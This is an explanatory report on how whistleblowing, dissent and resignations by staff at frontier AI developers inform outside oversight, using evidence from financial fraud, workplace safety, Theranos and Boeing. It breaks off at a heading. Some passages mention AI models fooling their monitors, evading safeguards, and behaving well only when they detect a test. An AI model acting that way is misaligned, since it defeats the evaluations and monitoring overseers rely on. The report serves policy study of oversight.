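# How internal dissent, whistleblowing and staff departures affect external oversight of AI developers

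## What outsiders cannot see, and how staff can tell them

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. External oversight is scrutiny of these companies by bodies they do not control, such as legislators, regulators, courts, outside evaluators, investors and journalists. Much of it relies on information that the companies choose to release. Employees know more, and some have acted on what they know. Some have engaged in internal dissent, which means objecting to their employer's conduct, either inside the company or in public. Some have engaged in whistleblowing, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Some have left, with or without saying why.

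Staff in other industries have long reported problems that outsiders could not see. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) collects cases from 15 industries, the earliest from 1978. But AI developers differ from most earlier employers because their most powerful products may do a great deal of work before any customer uses them.

### Facts that stay inside

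When a company releases a model, outsiders start to learn about it without the company's help, through user complaints, researchers' tests, news reports and competitors' analysis. A model that only employees use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that governments and the public therefore cannot reliably tell which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, whether the company follows its own safety protocols, or what worrying behaviour has turned up. By contrast, federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before testing starts.

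The gap between what staff and outsiders know is widest for unreleased models. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system change experimental code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers ought to answer about such models, including how long a model works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool the systems that monitor it. Outsiders mostly don't know the answers to the questions on the list, but an engineer on the right team could easily answer these three. Companies do volunteer some of this information. Anthropic, which decided what to disclose and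 when, reported that its Mythos model was in wide internal use late in its development, and that staff who used the preview version became about four times as productive on average.

Companies publish many test results, but readers usually don't know the circumstances of the tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want to know how much time outside testers had before release, how deep their access went, and whether the developer paid them. They cite a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 31% for openness about risk mitigations. That score is old, but the questions about testers also apply to results published since.

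A skipped check is harder to spot, because it leaves no result to publish. Suppose a developer promises in its public safety framework to run a certain test before putting a model to use, but the team runs out of time and goes ahead without it. The framework stays the same, so outsiders can't tell from reading it that the test was skipped. They can't see internal disagreement either, because the announcement that a model is ready looks the same whether the safety team agreed or fought the decision for a month. Even the company's directors may not hear of it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a team of auditors who report straight to the board, partly to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk.

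Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of computing use could alert competitors to a new model, and that a description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties. Intellectual property law is another barrier, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the most important reason to take whistleblowing seriously in AI, because insiders may be the only source left when trade secrecy blocks the usual ways of getting information.

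Regulation has begun to cover how developers use their own models internally. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reported that governance of internally used models "appears absent". California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. But Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't get the underlying test data and cannot independently verify the summaries. They describe the problem as circular, since oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. Companies sometimes get around this by inviting outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed.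 This suggests that such visits can be useful.

Bommasani and colleagues list three ways government could use these facts if they got out. Officials who buy AI systems need them to check what they are buying, lawmakers need to know what developers already do before deciding whether to require more, and understaffed enforcement agencies need to know where to look. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from a technology, which is a reason to make the facts public where that is safe. An outside evaluator could rerun a doubtful test, an investor could reprice the risk, and a court could treat an internal memo as evidence of what managers knew.

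### Six routes out

Staff can most easily object internally, by telling a manager, a safety committee, an audit team or the board. This can fix a problem quickly, but the person who receives the complaint may also be responsible for the problem. Schuett would make internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers, yet concedes that senior management can capture the auditors. Inviting outside reviewers to interview staff helps only to a degree. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves in such interviews, particularly if everyone at the company gains when it releases a model or its market value rises. Staff with confidentiality agreements may also fear that a frank answer would breach them. The paper suggests using anonymous surveys and private interviews, and having managers explain exactly what the agreements cover.

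A report to a regulator goes to a public body with legal powers, usually in confidence. It is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer from punishing the person who made it. Retaliation is punishment for dissent or disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. A leak passes information to journalists or others without the company's permission, usually anonymously. If the leak includes documents, readers can examine them without having to trust the leaker.

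The remaining routes are public from the start. An open letter is a statement signed by a group of people, sometimes from several companies, and it typically contains opinions and demands but few confidential facts. In a public resignation, a person leaves and says openly that the employer's conduct is the reason. Testimony means answering questions before a legislature or a court, often under oath. Its advantage over a letter is that the questioner can press for whatever the witness left out.

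People combine these routes and move between them. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside. These figures do not prove that internal channels fail, because Beri and Baker drew the cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. Those lists would not include an employee who complained to a manager and got the problem fixed.

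### Five levels of effect

How far did an act by staff reach? Five levels make it possible to compare one episode with another.

1. Attention: the press, the public or lawmakers take notice.
2. A company promise: the employer says that it will change something.
3. A proposed rule or an investigation: an outside body begins to use its powers, but nothing yet binds the company.
4. A binding rule or penalty: a statute, a court order, a fine.
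5. Changed conduct: the company does something differently.

The levels run from talk to changes in company conduct, which are the purpose of oversight, but they need not happen in that order. A company can change its conduct the week after an internal complaint, without a new law or any press coverage, and a law can pass without changing what companies do. The American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties through its whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. Those penalties clearly belong to the fourth level, but they don't show whether the firms that paid behaved better afterwards. For AI developers, that is hard to establish because outsiders have trouble seeing how a company behaves. Claims about the fifth level therefore need more evidence than claims about the first.

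Timing alone does not show whether a resignation caused the bill or company policy that followed it. The bill may have been in draft for a year, and the company may have already planned the policy.

### Exit and voice

The standard vocabulary for an employee's choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline, which are leaving (exit) and staying to object (voice). Economists had mostly trusted exit to correct bad firms, since a firm that loses its customers must improve or close. Hirschman began to doubt this because of Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers with the most reason to complain had switched to the roads. The railway had public money, so losing their business did it little harm, and the people who might have put pressure on its managers were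 gone.

The general argument is that the people who care most about quality notice a decline earliest and mind it most, so they are the first to leave if they have a good alternative. They are also the people who would have objected hardest. When leaving is easy, an organisation therefore loses its best critics, and those who remain are on average more tolerant of the decline.

A frontier developer fits this description rather well. The researcher most troubled by thin safety testing is likely to be good at testing, and rivals want such people. Beri and Baker mention a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who leaves quietly for a competitor can therefore gain financially. Leaving with a public accusation is riskier in what Beri and Baker call a relatively tight-knit industry, where the next employer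 may well know the last one. The incentives therefore favour quiet departures, from which outsiders learn least.

Hirschman also argued the opposite, that the possibility of exit strengthens voice because managers listen more to people they might lose. This works only while the person is still there and the threat to leave is believable. Loyalty helps, he thought, by keeping people in place long enough to try objecting, provided that everyone knows it has limits. His example of loyalty without limits was the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private and never resigned. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, which made them easy to discount.

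Both arguments can hold at once, and which one dominates depends on how hard it is to leave. A later reply to Hirschman, *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and also when they cannot leave at all, and that problems arise when leaving is possible but difficult. The argument concerns public services and may not carry over to firms. If it does, AI staff could well be in this middle group, because they are free to leave but would lose shares that have not yet vested.

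Hirschman also saw that people can still have a stake in an organisation after they leave it. If its failures harm everybody, they also harm former members, who therefore have a reason to keep fighting it from outside. Someone who resigns publicly uses both exit and voice, by leaving and objecting at the same time.

### Who has to speak first

Hirschman's argument concerns the loss of one critic at a time. The sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers a way to work out how that loss affects everyone else. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point at which they begin to see more benefit than harm in joining. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he listed strikes as another application. Being one of a few strikers is dangerous, so workers watch how many others have committed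 themselves, and teachers without tenure should have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

Suppose ten employees share a worry about a model, and each will speak once a certain number of the others have. That number, the employee's threshold, is 0 for the first employee, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9 for the tenth. The first employee speaks without waiting for anyone. That prompts the second to speak, and those two prompt the third. One more employee speaks in each round, so all ten have spoken after ten rounds.

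If the first employee leaves quietly before anyone speaks, nine people remain, with thresholds from 1 to 9. Nobody's condition is met, so they all stay silent, although they are exactly as worried as before. If the same person leaves publicly, and colleagues count that as the first act of speaking, the second employee's condition is met and all nine remaining employees speak, one by one.

The effect depends on which employee leaves. If the employee with threshold 4 leaves quietly instead, the first four still speak, but the next employee is waiting for five, so the protest stops at four. Hirschman argued that the people who care most leave first. These people will also tend to have the lowest thresholds, so easy exit removes those who would have to speak first for others to follow. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can have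 the same effect on those who stay, because someone who might have left publicly leaves quietly.

The example's weak point is its assumption that employees will count someone who resigns publicly as one more colleague speaking out. Employees wait partly for safety in numbers, and someone who has left cannot share the risk of dismissal with those still employed. Colleagues might reasonably decide that a former employee's statement changes nothing for them, in which case the public resignation would prompt no more of them to speak up than the quiet one did.

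A later study also suggests that cascades are less fragile than Granovetter's arithmetic implies. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the fixed trigger with a probability, so that people occasionally act before their threshold is reached or hold back after it has been. At one of the noise levels they used, someone waiting for a tenth of the group to act has about a 12% chance of acting in any given round even if no one else has. In their simulations, a little randomness kept small gaps in the distribution of thresholds from deciding the outcome, and it could start a cascade in a group with no instigator. The effect grew with the size of the group. Losing the first person to speak out may therefore delay a protest at a large company without preventing it.

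Granovetter's warning that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes" still holds after the correction. A silent workforce may be content, or it may need only one more person to speak out before it openly revolts. If ten employees do speak out, they may not be equally alarmed, since the last did so only after nine others had.

### What a costly departure is worth as evidence

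An outsider who cannot inspect the model can treat a staff member's departure as evidence about whether the model is dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more likely the departure is if the danger is real than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the outsider multiplies the prior odds of danger by that ratio.

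Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious hidden danger at a company, which is odds of 1 to 9. A well-placed employee then publicly resigns over it, and such a resignation is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The outsider should now take the danger much more seriously, but should still think it more likely than not that there is none.

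The ratio stays high when the act requires a personal sacrifice. Complaining in an anonymous survey requires none. Perhaps 60% of staff would do it if the danger were real and 40% if it were not, a ratio of 1.5, which raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to only about 14%. Few people resign in public in either case, but if 4% would do so when the danger is real and 1% when it is not, the ratio is 4. Such a resignation is a costly signal, meaning that people believe it because someone who did not mean it would be unwilling to make the sacrifice. In 2024, for example, an employee leaving OpenAI was prepared to give up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

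Employees who make a sacrifice to speak out show that they are sincere, but a sincere employee can still be wrong or have seen only part of the problem. Motives can also be mixed. Beri and Baker found signs of moral motivation in at least 87% of their cases and signs of a grudge in at least a third. And an employee who resigns gives up less than it appears if a better job is already waiting.

Company size also matters. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest if there is no danger, and a 0.4% chance if there is. The ratio for any one person is still 4, but the chance that at least one person resigns is about 63% without the danger and 98% with it, a ratio of about 1.6. Somebody who thought the probability of danger was 10%, and who hears only that "an employee has quit in protest", should raise it to about 15%. Who resigned and what that person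 was in a position to see also matter.

If the two people had reached their views separately, the second resignation would count as much as the first, raising the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, or a probability of 64%. But their views are usually not independent. If both resigned over the same memo, the second departure mostly confirms that the memo was alarming, which the first had already suggested. If the ratio for the second is 1.25, the probability rises only to about 36%. If the second person left because the first had, it stays at 31%. Similarly, when a warning gathers supporters as it spreads, as one from AI company staff did in 2026, late supporters add numbers and may help protect one another, but they add less evidence than early ones.

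For a regulator, raising a probability from 10% to 31% may justify a closer look, but it does not establish that anybody broke a rule, and "I have lost confidence in the leadership" gives an agency no document to demand. According to figures Beri and Baker cite, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and only 47 whistleblowers received an award. Those awards need not have come from that year's tips, and a tip can be useful without earning one, but the volume alone explains why an agency would favour tips it can check. A legislator can call a hearing on the strength of a resignation letter and ask for the missing facts there. An agency choosing among thousands of leads needs to know at the start which model and test are involved, which week the events took place, and who has the record.

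## Whistleblowing in other industries since the 1970s

An agency that receives a report from an employee still has to check whether it is true and then act on it. Since the 2000s researchers have tried to measure how much such reports help, mostly with data on financial fraud at American companies. The reports seem to help, though in most of the studies it is hard to separate the effect of a report from the seriousness of the misconduct behind it.

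### Protection and rewards in American law

In the early 1970s most American employers could dismiss a worker for almost any reason, including for reporting a hazard. Many states then adopted the public policy exception, which forbids employers to fire people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) attributes 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the exception. Statutes against retaliatory firing also improved safety, but only where the penalties for breaking them were strong enough. This is some of the best evidence that protecting staff changes what companies do, since deaths at work are hard to hide. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing, because the exception also protected injured workers who claimed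 compensation, and the cost of those claims may have led employers to improve safety too.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made it illegal for publicly traded companies to punish employees for reporting suspected fraud. It also required these companies to set up internal reporting systems. Employees who suffer retaliation complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, which must pass the fraud allegation on to the SEC. *Employers Beware*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, says employees need only show that their report contributed to their dismissal. They do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024.

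Sarbanes-Oxley protected whistleblowers but did not reward them. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 added a reward for people who give the SEC original information about breaches of securities law. If the information leads to sanctions of at least $1 million, the informant receives between 10% and 30% of the money (McLucas, Wertheimer and June, *Year Three of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, 2013). Dodd-Frank also gave whistleblowers a new right to sue over retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that only people who have reported to the SEC can use it. An employee who has told only a manager must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. A separate SEC rule bars companies from obstructing reports to the agency, although the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects less aggressive enforcement of it (*Whistleblowing in Focus*).

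Under the US False Claims Act of 1863, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15% to 30%. This is called a qui tam suit. The law let researchers compare industries where employees could earn a large reward with industries where they could not.

### Who uncovers fraud

Congress wrote Sarbanes-Oxley on the assumption that auditors and regulators should have caught Enron. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who had caught fraud in practice. They began with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, removed suits that looked frivolous, and were left with 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. For each, they read roughly 800 news articles to identify who first exposed it.

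In 152 of the cases, somebody other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees accounted for 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for 7%. The figure for employees may well be too low, because insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers. It also includes only employees who were the first to disclose a fraud. This excludes Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because Dyck and colleagues traced the first disclosure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

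Their explanation for the employees' share is that staff come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while a lawyer or securities regulator has to look for it. Money also mattered. In health care, where qui tam suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in all other industries. Successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

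Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards, and statistical controls can remove only some of those differences. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) reduced this problem by studying appeals-court decisions that made qui tam suits more lucrative. Whistleblowers filed more suits after these decisions, and the government chose to join a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra suits were not mostly opportunistic. The legal basis for these rewards is now less secure, because a federal district court held the qui tam provision unconstitutional in 2024, as another edition of Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* noted. The government still recovered about $6.9 billion under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, a record, according to the whistleblower law firm Constantine Cannon.

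Protection without rewards was less effective. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Sarbanes-Oxley's protections had led more employees to come forward, but their data ended in 2004, so they could observe only about two years. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. The study's main weakness is that it covers only frauds that came out, so it omits those that employees noticed but kept quiet about and those that a manager stopped early because an employee complained.

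### Heavier penalties and cleaner accounts

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) tests whether whistleblowers make a difference to enforcement cases, which isn't obvious because regulators can demand documents and question staff without one. The study matched cases brought by the SEC and the Justice Department with employees' complaints, including 934 that OSHA received between 2002 and 2010. The trade magazine *CFO* puts the total at 658 cases, of which 22.5% involved a whistleblower.

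Enforcement cases involving a whistleblower ended in harsher penalties. When a firm paid a penalty, the predicted amount was $8.7 million without a whistleblower and about $30.5 million with one, according to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). Predicted prison sentences rose from 22.5 months to 41.9. A few enormous cases can distort such averages, and the researchers urged caution. A 2015 draft of their study, with a sample reaching back to 1978, put the average increase in firms' penalties at $77 million, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

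Another explanation may be that the worst frauds attract both whistleblowers and heavy penalties. Call and colleagues controlled for the factors that officials say they consider, such as the harm to shareholders and how many people in the company were complicit. They could not control for what only the insiders knew, or see whether investigators had used the employee's information. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the complaint came after the inquiry had begun, so the study provides little evidence about how misconduct is discovered. If the effect is real, it probably comes from insiders helping investigators understand a case that was already open.

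Penalties are the fourth level of effect, but regulators want the fifth, which is changed conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared firms that faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar firms that did not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused firms and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation. Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference* quotes Wilde's explanation that a complaint "puts management on notice" that regulators may be looking more closely.

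The sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, by the watchdog group POGO. It therefore excluded whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation or never complained of it to OSHA. These firms had been unusually likely to misreport before the allegation, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because extreme cases tend to move back towards the average. The comparison with other firms helps with this problem only if those firms' accounts had looked equally suspicious beforehand.

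Leaks can also change behaviour, and faster. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examines the effects of the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. Depositors suddenly pulled money out of tax havens, and banks known for assisting tax evasion lost market value. The banks most involved lost the most, and those with no known ties to evasion lost nothing. A general fall in bank shares is therefore an unlikely explanation. Customers were deterred by the fear that their own names might be leaked next, before any regulator had to prove a case.

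### Complaints inside the company

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that firms whose staff filed more internal reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. They used records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, obtained from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal whistleblowing systems. In a 2018 summary of an earlier draft on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they reported that firms one standard deviation higher in their use of the system paid 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years and had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits.

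Stubben and Welch infer that managers learn of problems early and fix them. But companies choose how seriously to take their hotlines, and managers who promote one are probably better at avoiding lawsuits in other ways. The draft also found that firms with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, which fits either explanation. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) gives another reason for doubt. It reports a laboratory experiment that supports the claim in its title, and argues that punishment is usually mild and hesitant in practice.

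When the SEC was preparing to pay for tips, some companies objected that rewards would draw employees away from sound internal channels. The companies that lobbied had weaker internal compliance systems than those that did not, according to research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Their concern still had some basis, since Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after Dodd-Frank. That share had never been large. Only 0.7% of reports concerned accounting, while 54.9% concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination.

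### What speaking up costs

Employees who expect to be fired for reporting a hazard should report more often if losing the job hurts them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired but are not directly connected with safety. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints had substance. The effect appeared mainly at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

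In an undated abstract of *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos estimated that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This estimate is a long extrapolation from changes in unemployment benefits, and no actual law prevents every dismissal. The paper's main result is more secure, and Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found a similar one when benefits fell. After North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits, the selectivity of harassment charges rose by more than 30%, which suggests that people with weaker or less serious cases were keeping quiet.

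Legal protection shields whistleblowers from retaliation only if somebody enforces it. During the pandemic, OSHA received 1,744 complaints from workers who said they had suffered retaliation for raising concerns about COVID-19. By the time the worker advocacy group NELP published *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, the agency had dismissed more than half without investigating and had investigated and resolved 2%. Some retaliation also extends beyond the employee's own firm. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) describes a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 people in the British construction industry, including whistleblowers and workers who had raised safety concerns. More than 40 firms each paid £3,000 a year to consult it.

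Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each of 30 whistleblower cases, and filled in 58 fields per case from interviews, news reports and academic articles. Where facts were missing, they report a range. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases had the feature in question, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did. Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. Between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers, though 17–30% ended up better off. Four people received death threats.

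Beri and Baker found that before reporting, people were discouraged by fear of retaliation in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. Like Beri and Baker, an earlier study that was not limited to famous cases found that whistleblowers tended to move from internal to external reporting. Beri and Baker saw moral motives in nearly all of their cases. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers gives this some support, since they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons even though they stood to win rewards. Only four of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence on whether financial rewards encourage people to report.

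### Why famous cases mislead

All of Beri and Baker's cases were famous successes, so they cannot show how often whistleblowing works. Suppose employees make 1,000 reports, 50 succeed, and 30 of those become famous. Anyone who studies only the famous cases will see 30 successes out of 30, and would see the same result if 500 reports had succeeded. Even careful study of those cases cannot reveal whether the success rate is 5% or 50%.

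The other percentages may also be off, and it is hard to say in which direction. Retaliation could be more common among famous whistleblowers than among ordinary ones, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story. But an employee whom the company frightened into silence will not be on any list. Beri and Baker accept that their figure for anonymity, 13%, is almost certainly too low, because an anonymous person rarely becomes famous. Government inspection data also cover violations incompletely when workers do not complain, as Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) point out in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*. They surveyed workers directly to get around this.

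Measuring the success rate of whistleblowing would require a list of reports compiled before their outcomes were known, such as every tip an agency received in a given month. The SEC has such a list, but it publishes totals rather than the outcome of each tip.

### More tips than an agency can read

The totals suggest that handling tips is a problem, as well as getting people to report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, up from just over 18,000 the year before. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that between 30 and 50 people sift them. If so, each would have had 500 to 830 tips that year, or two or three every working day. These averages overstate the workload because two people sent more than half of the tips, but even without those, each member of staff would have had more than 200.

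The 47 awards that year are a sign of progress compared with the programme's early years. Call and colleagues counted only 34 people who received awards between 2011, when the SEC's whistleblower office opened, and 2016. However, the number of awards is a poor measure of how many tips were useful.

An agency can also mishandle a tip it has read. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fund five times over nine years before the fund collapsed. It was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. Such failures probably discourage later tips. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of whistleblower programmes or unsure whether a regulator will investigate, and that agencies increasingly publicise their work to reassure them.

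### Theranos and Boeing

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, found that its machines gave unreliable results. Both reported this internally and then resigned in 2014. Shultz had also written under an alias to New York State's health department about how the company handled its quality tests, with no public result. In September 2015 Cheung sent a complaint to the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived at the company's laboratory later that month.

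In January 2016 the agency announced that it had found problems there serious enough to put patients in immediate danger. Theranos withdrew two years of results from its own machines. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years. Holmes was later convicted of defrauding investors. The company was also under pressure from the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, who was investigating it at the same time with help from Shultz, Cheung and other former staff, and who published his first article in October 2015. American laboratories face a routine inspection about every two years, so inspectors would have come eventually, but Cheung's letter gave them an account of where to look.

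Boeing staff reported problems for years. John Barnett, one of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, was a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. He complained about metal shavings near wiring and defective parts that had gone missing. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, confirmed that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 such parts and ordered it to take corrective action. Barnett also filed a retaliation complaint that year. It was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

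Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged his superiors in June 2018 to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they kept the line running. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within the next nine months, killing 346 people. Heeding Pierson may not have prevented the crashes, because his warning concerned work on the factory floor and investigators mainly blamed flight-control software that reacted to a faulty sensor. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered it without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The FAA then limited production and sent in more inspectors, which was much closer than the grounding to what Pierson had asked for more than five years earlier.

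The difference between the two companies probably has several causes. Cheung described specific failings in one laboratory to an agency that could inspect it within weeks and close it on its own authority. Pierson and others at Boeing described pressure and carelessness across vast factories, which an inspector can't confirm by checking one set of records. The FAA also delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, so it depends on the company for some of its information. Stopping Boeing's production would have hurt airlines around the world, whereas closing Theranos's laboratory inconvenienced few people outside Theranos. Regulators did confirm some of what Boeing's staff told them and ordered the particular faults corrected, but they imposed broader limits only after a visible accident.

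### What carries over to AI developers

Employees were useful at these companies because they saw evidence in their ordinary work that outsiders could find only with great effort, and the same is true of staff at frontier developers. The findings on retaliation should also apply, at least in direction, because AI researchers have the same reasons as anyone else to fear dismissal. But the sums of money at stake are very different. A rise in unemployment benefits that might sway a warehouse worker would make little difference to an engineer with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

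Anonymity may protect AI staff less than it protects a clerk at a large bank. *Snitches Get Stitches* examined a British whistleblowing charity's published cases and found that in most of them only a few people, and sometimes just one, had known the information. The source of a report about an unreleased model could easily be one of only five or six people.

Reports about AI may also depend more heavily on colleagues' support. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, outsiders cannot easily verify the wrongdoing, so the outcome depends on whether colleagues support the person who reports it. They are less likely to do so if the wrongdoing implicates them too or if managers have strong control over their careers. Protecting the whistleblower's job changes neither of these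 things and has no effect on colleagues' support in the model. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but a similar problem could arise there if a researcher reported that their team had cut short a safety test, because the colleagues best able to confirm the report would have taken part.

Researchers could measure the effects of whistleblowing in finance because companies publish audited accounts, and in workplace safety because injuries are recorded. Wilde, for example, found that misreporting fell at accused firms. Nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable record of how carefully it tests its internal models, so even if a whistleblower's report changed the developer's conduct, the change might not appear in any data.

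The biggest obstacle is that these laws mostly cover reports of broken rules. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company has committed certain kinds of fraud or violated securities rules. Dodd-Frank pays whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty. Beri and Baker suggest offering AI whistleblowers a larger percentage than the SEC does, but they would still receive nothing if no agency could impose a penalty. Cheung could describe breaches of laboratory regulations that had been in force for decades. An AI engineer might instead discover that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and that the company intends to use it anyway. If no law requires the test or forbids the use, this danger is not a violation, and the SEC has no rule to enforce.

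The engineer might still have a case if the company had told investors that the model was safe, since a false statement like that can be securities fraud. But the engineer would be relying on laws written for other purposes, and the dispute would be about what shareholders knew rather than public safety. Sarbanes-Oxley also mainly covers publicly traded companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic were not in their early years. Lawmakers have started to address the gap, beginning with California's SB 53, which protects certain employees who report a serious danger even if the company has broken no rule.

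## How companies divided their critics before AI: tobacco in the 1990s

Information from insiders does little until someone outside the company acts on it, often a campaign group that can lobby for new rules or support a lawsuit. But campaigners disagree about what to demand, as critics of AI companies do, and a company may gain by making the disagreement worse. The evidence on this is unusually good for the tobacco industry, because lawsuits forced it to release about seven million internal documents, including plans to split its opponents.

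Insiders helped create the pressure on the tobacco industry. In 1995, Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, published leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. They showed that the industry had known for 30 years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. In CorpWatch's 1997 interview *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement*, he said that these papers, a series of whistleblowers and evidence from lawsuits had left the industry "on the ropes".

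### Duchin's four kinds of activist

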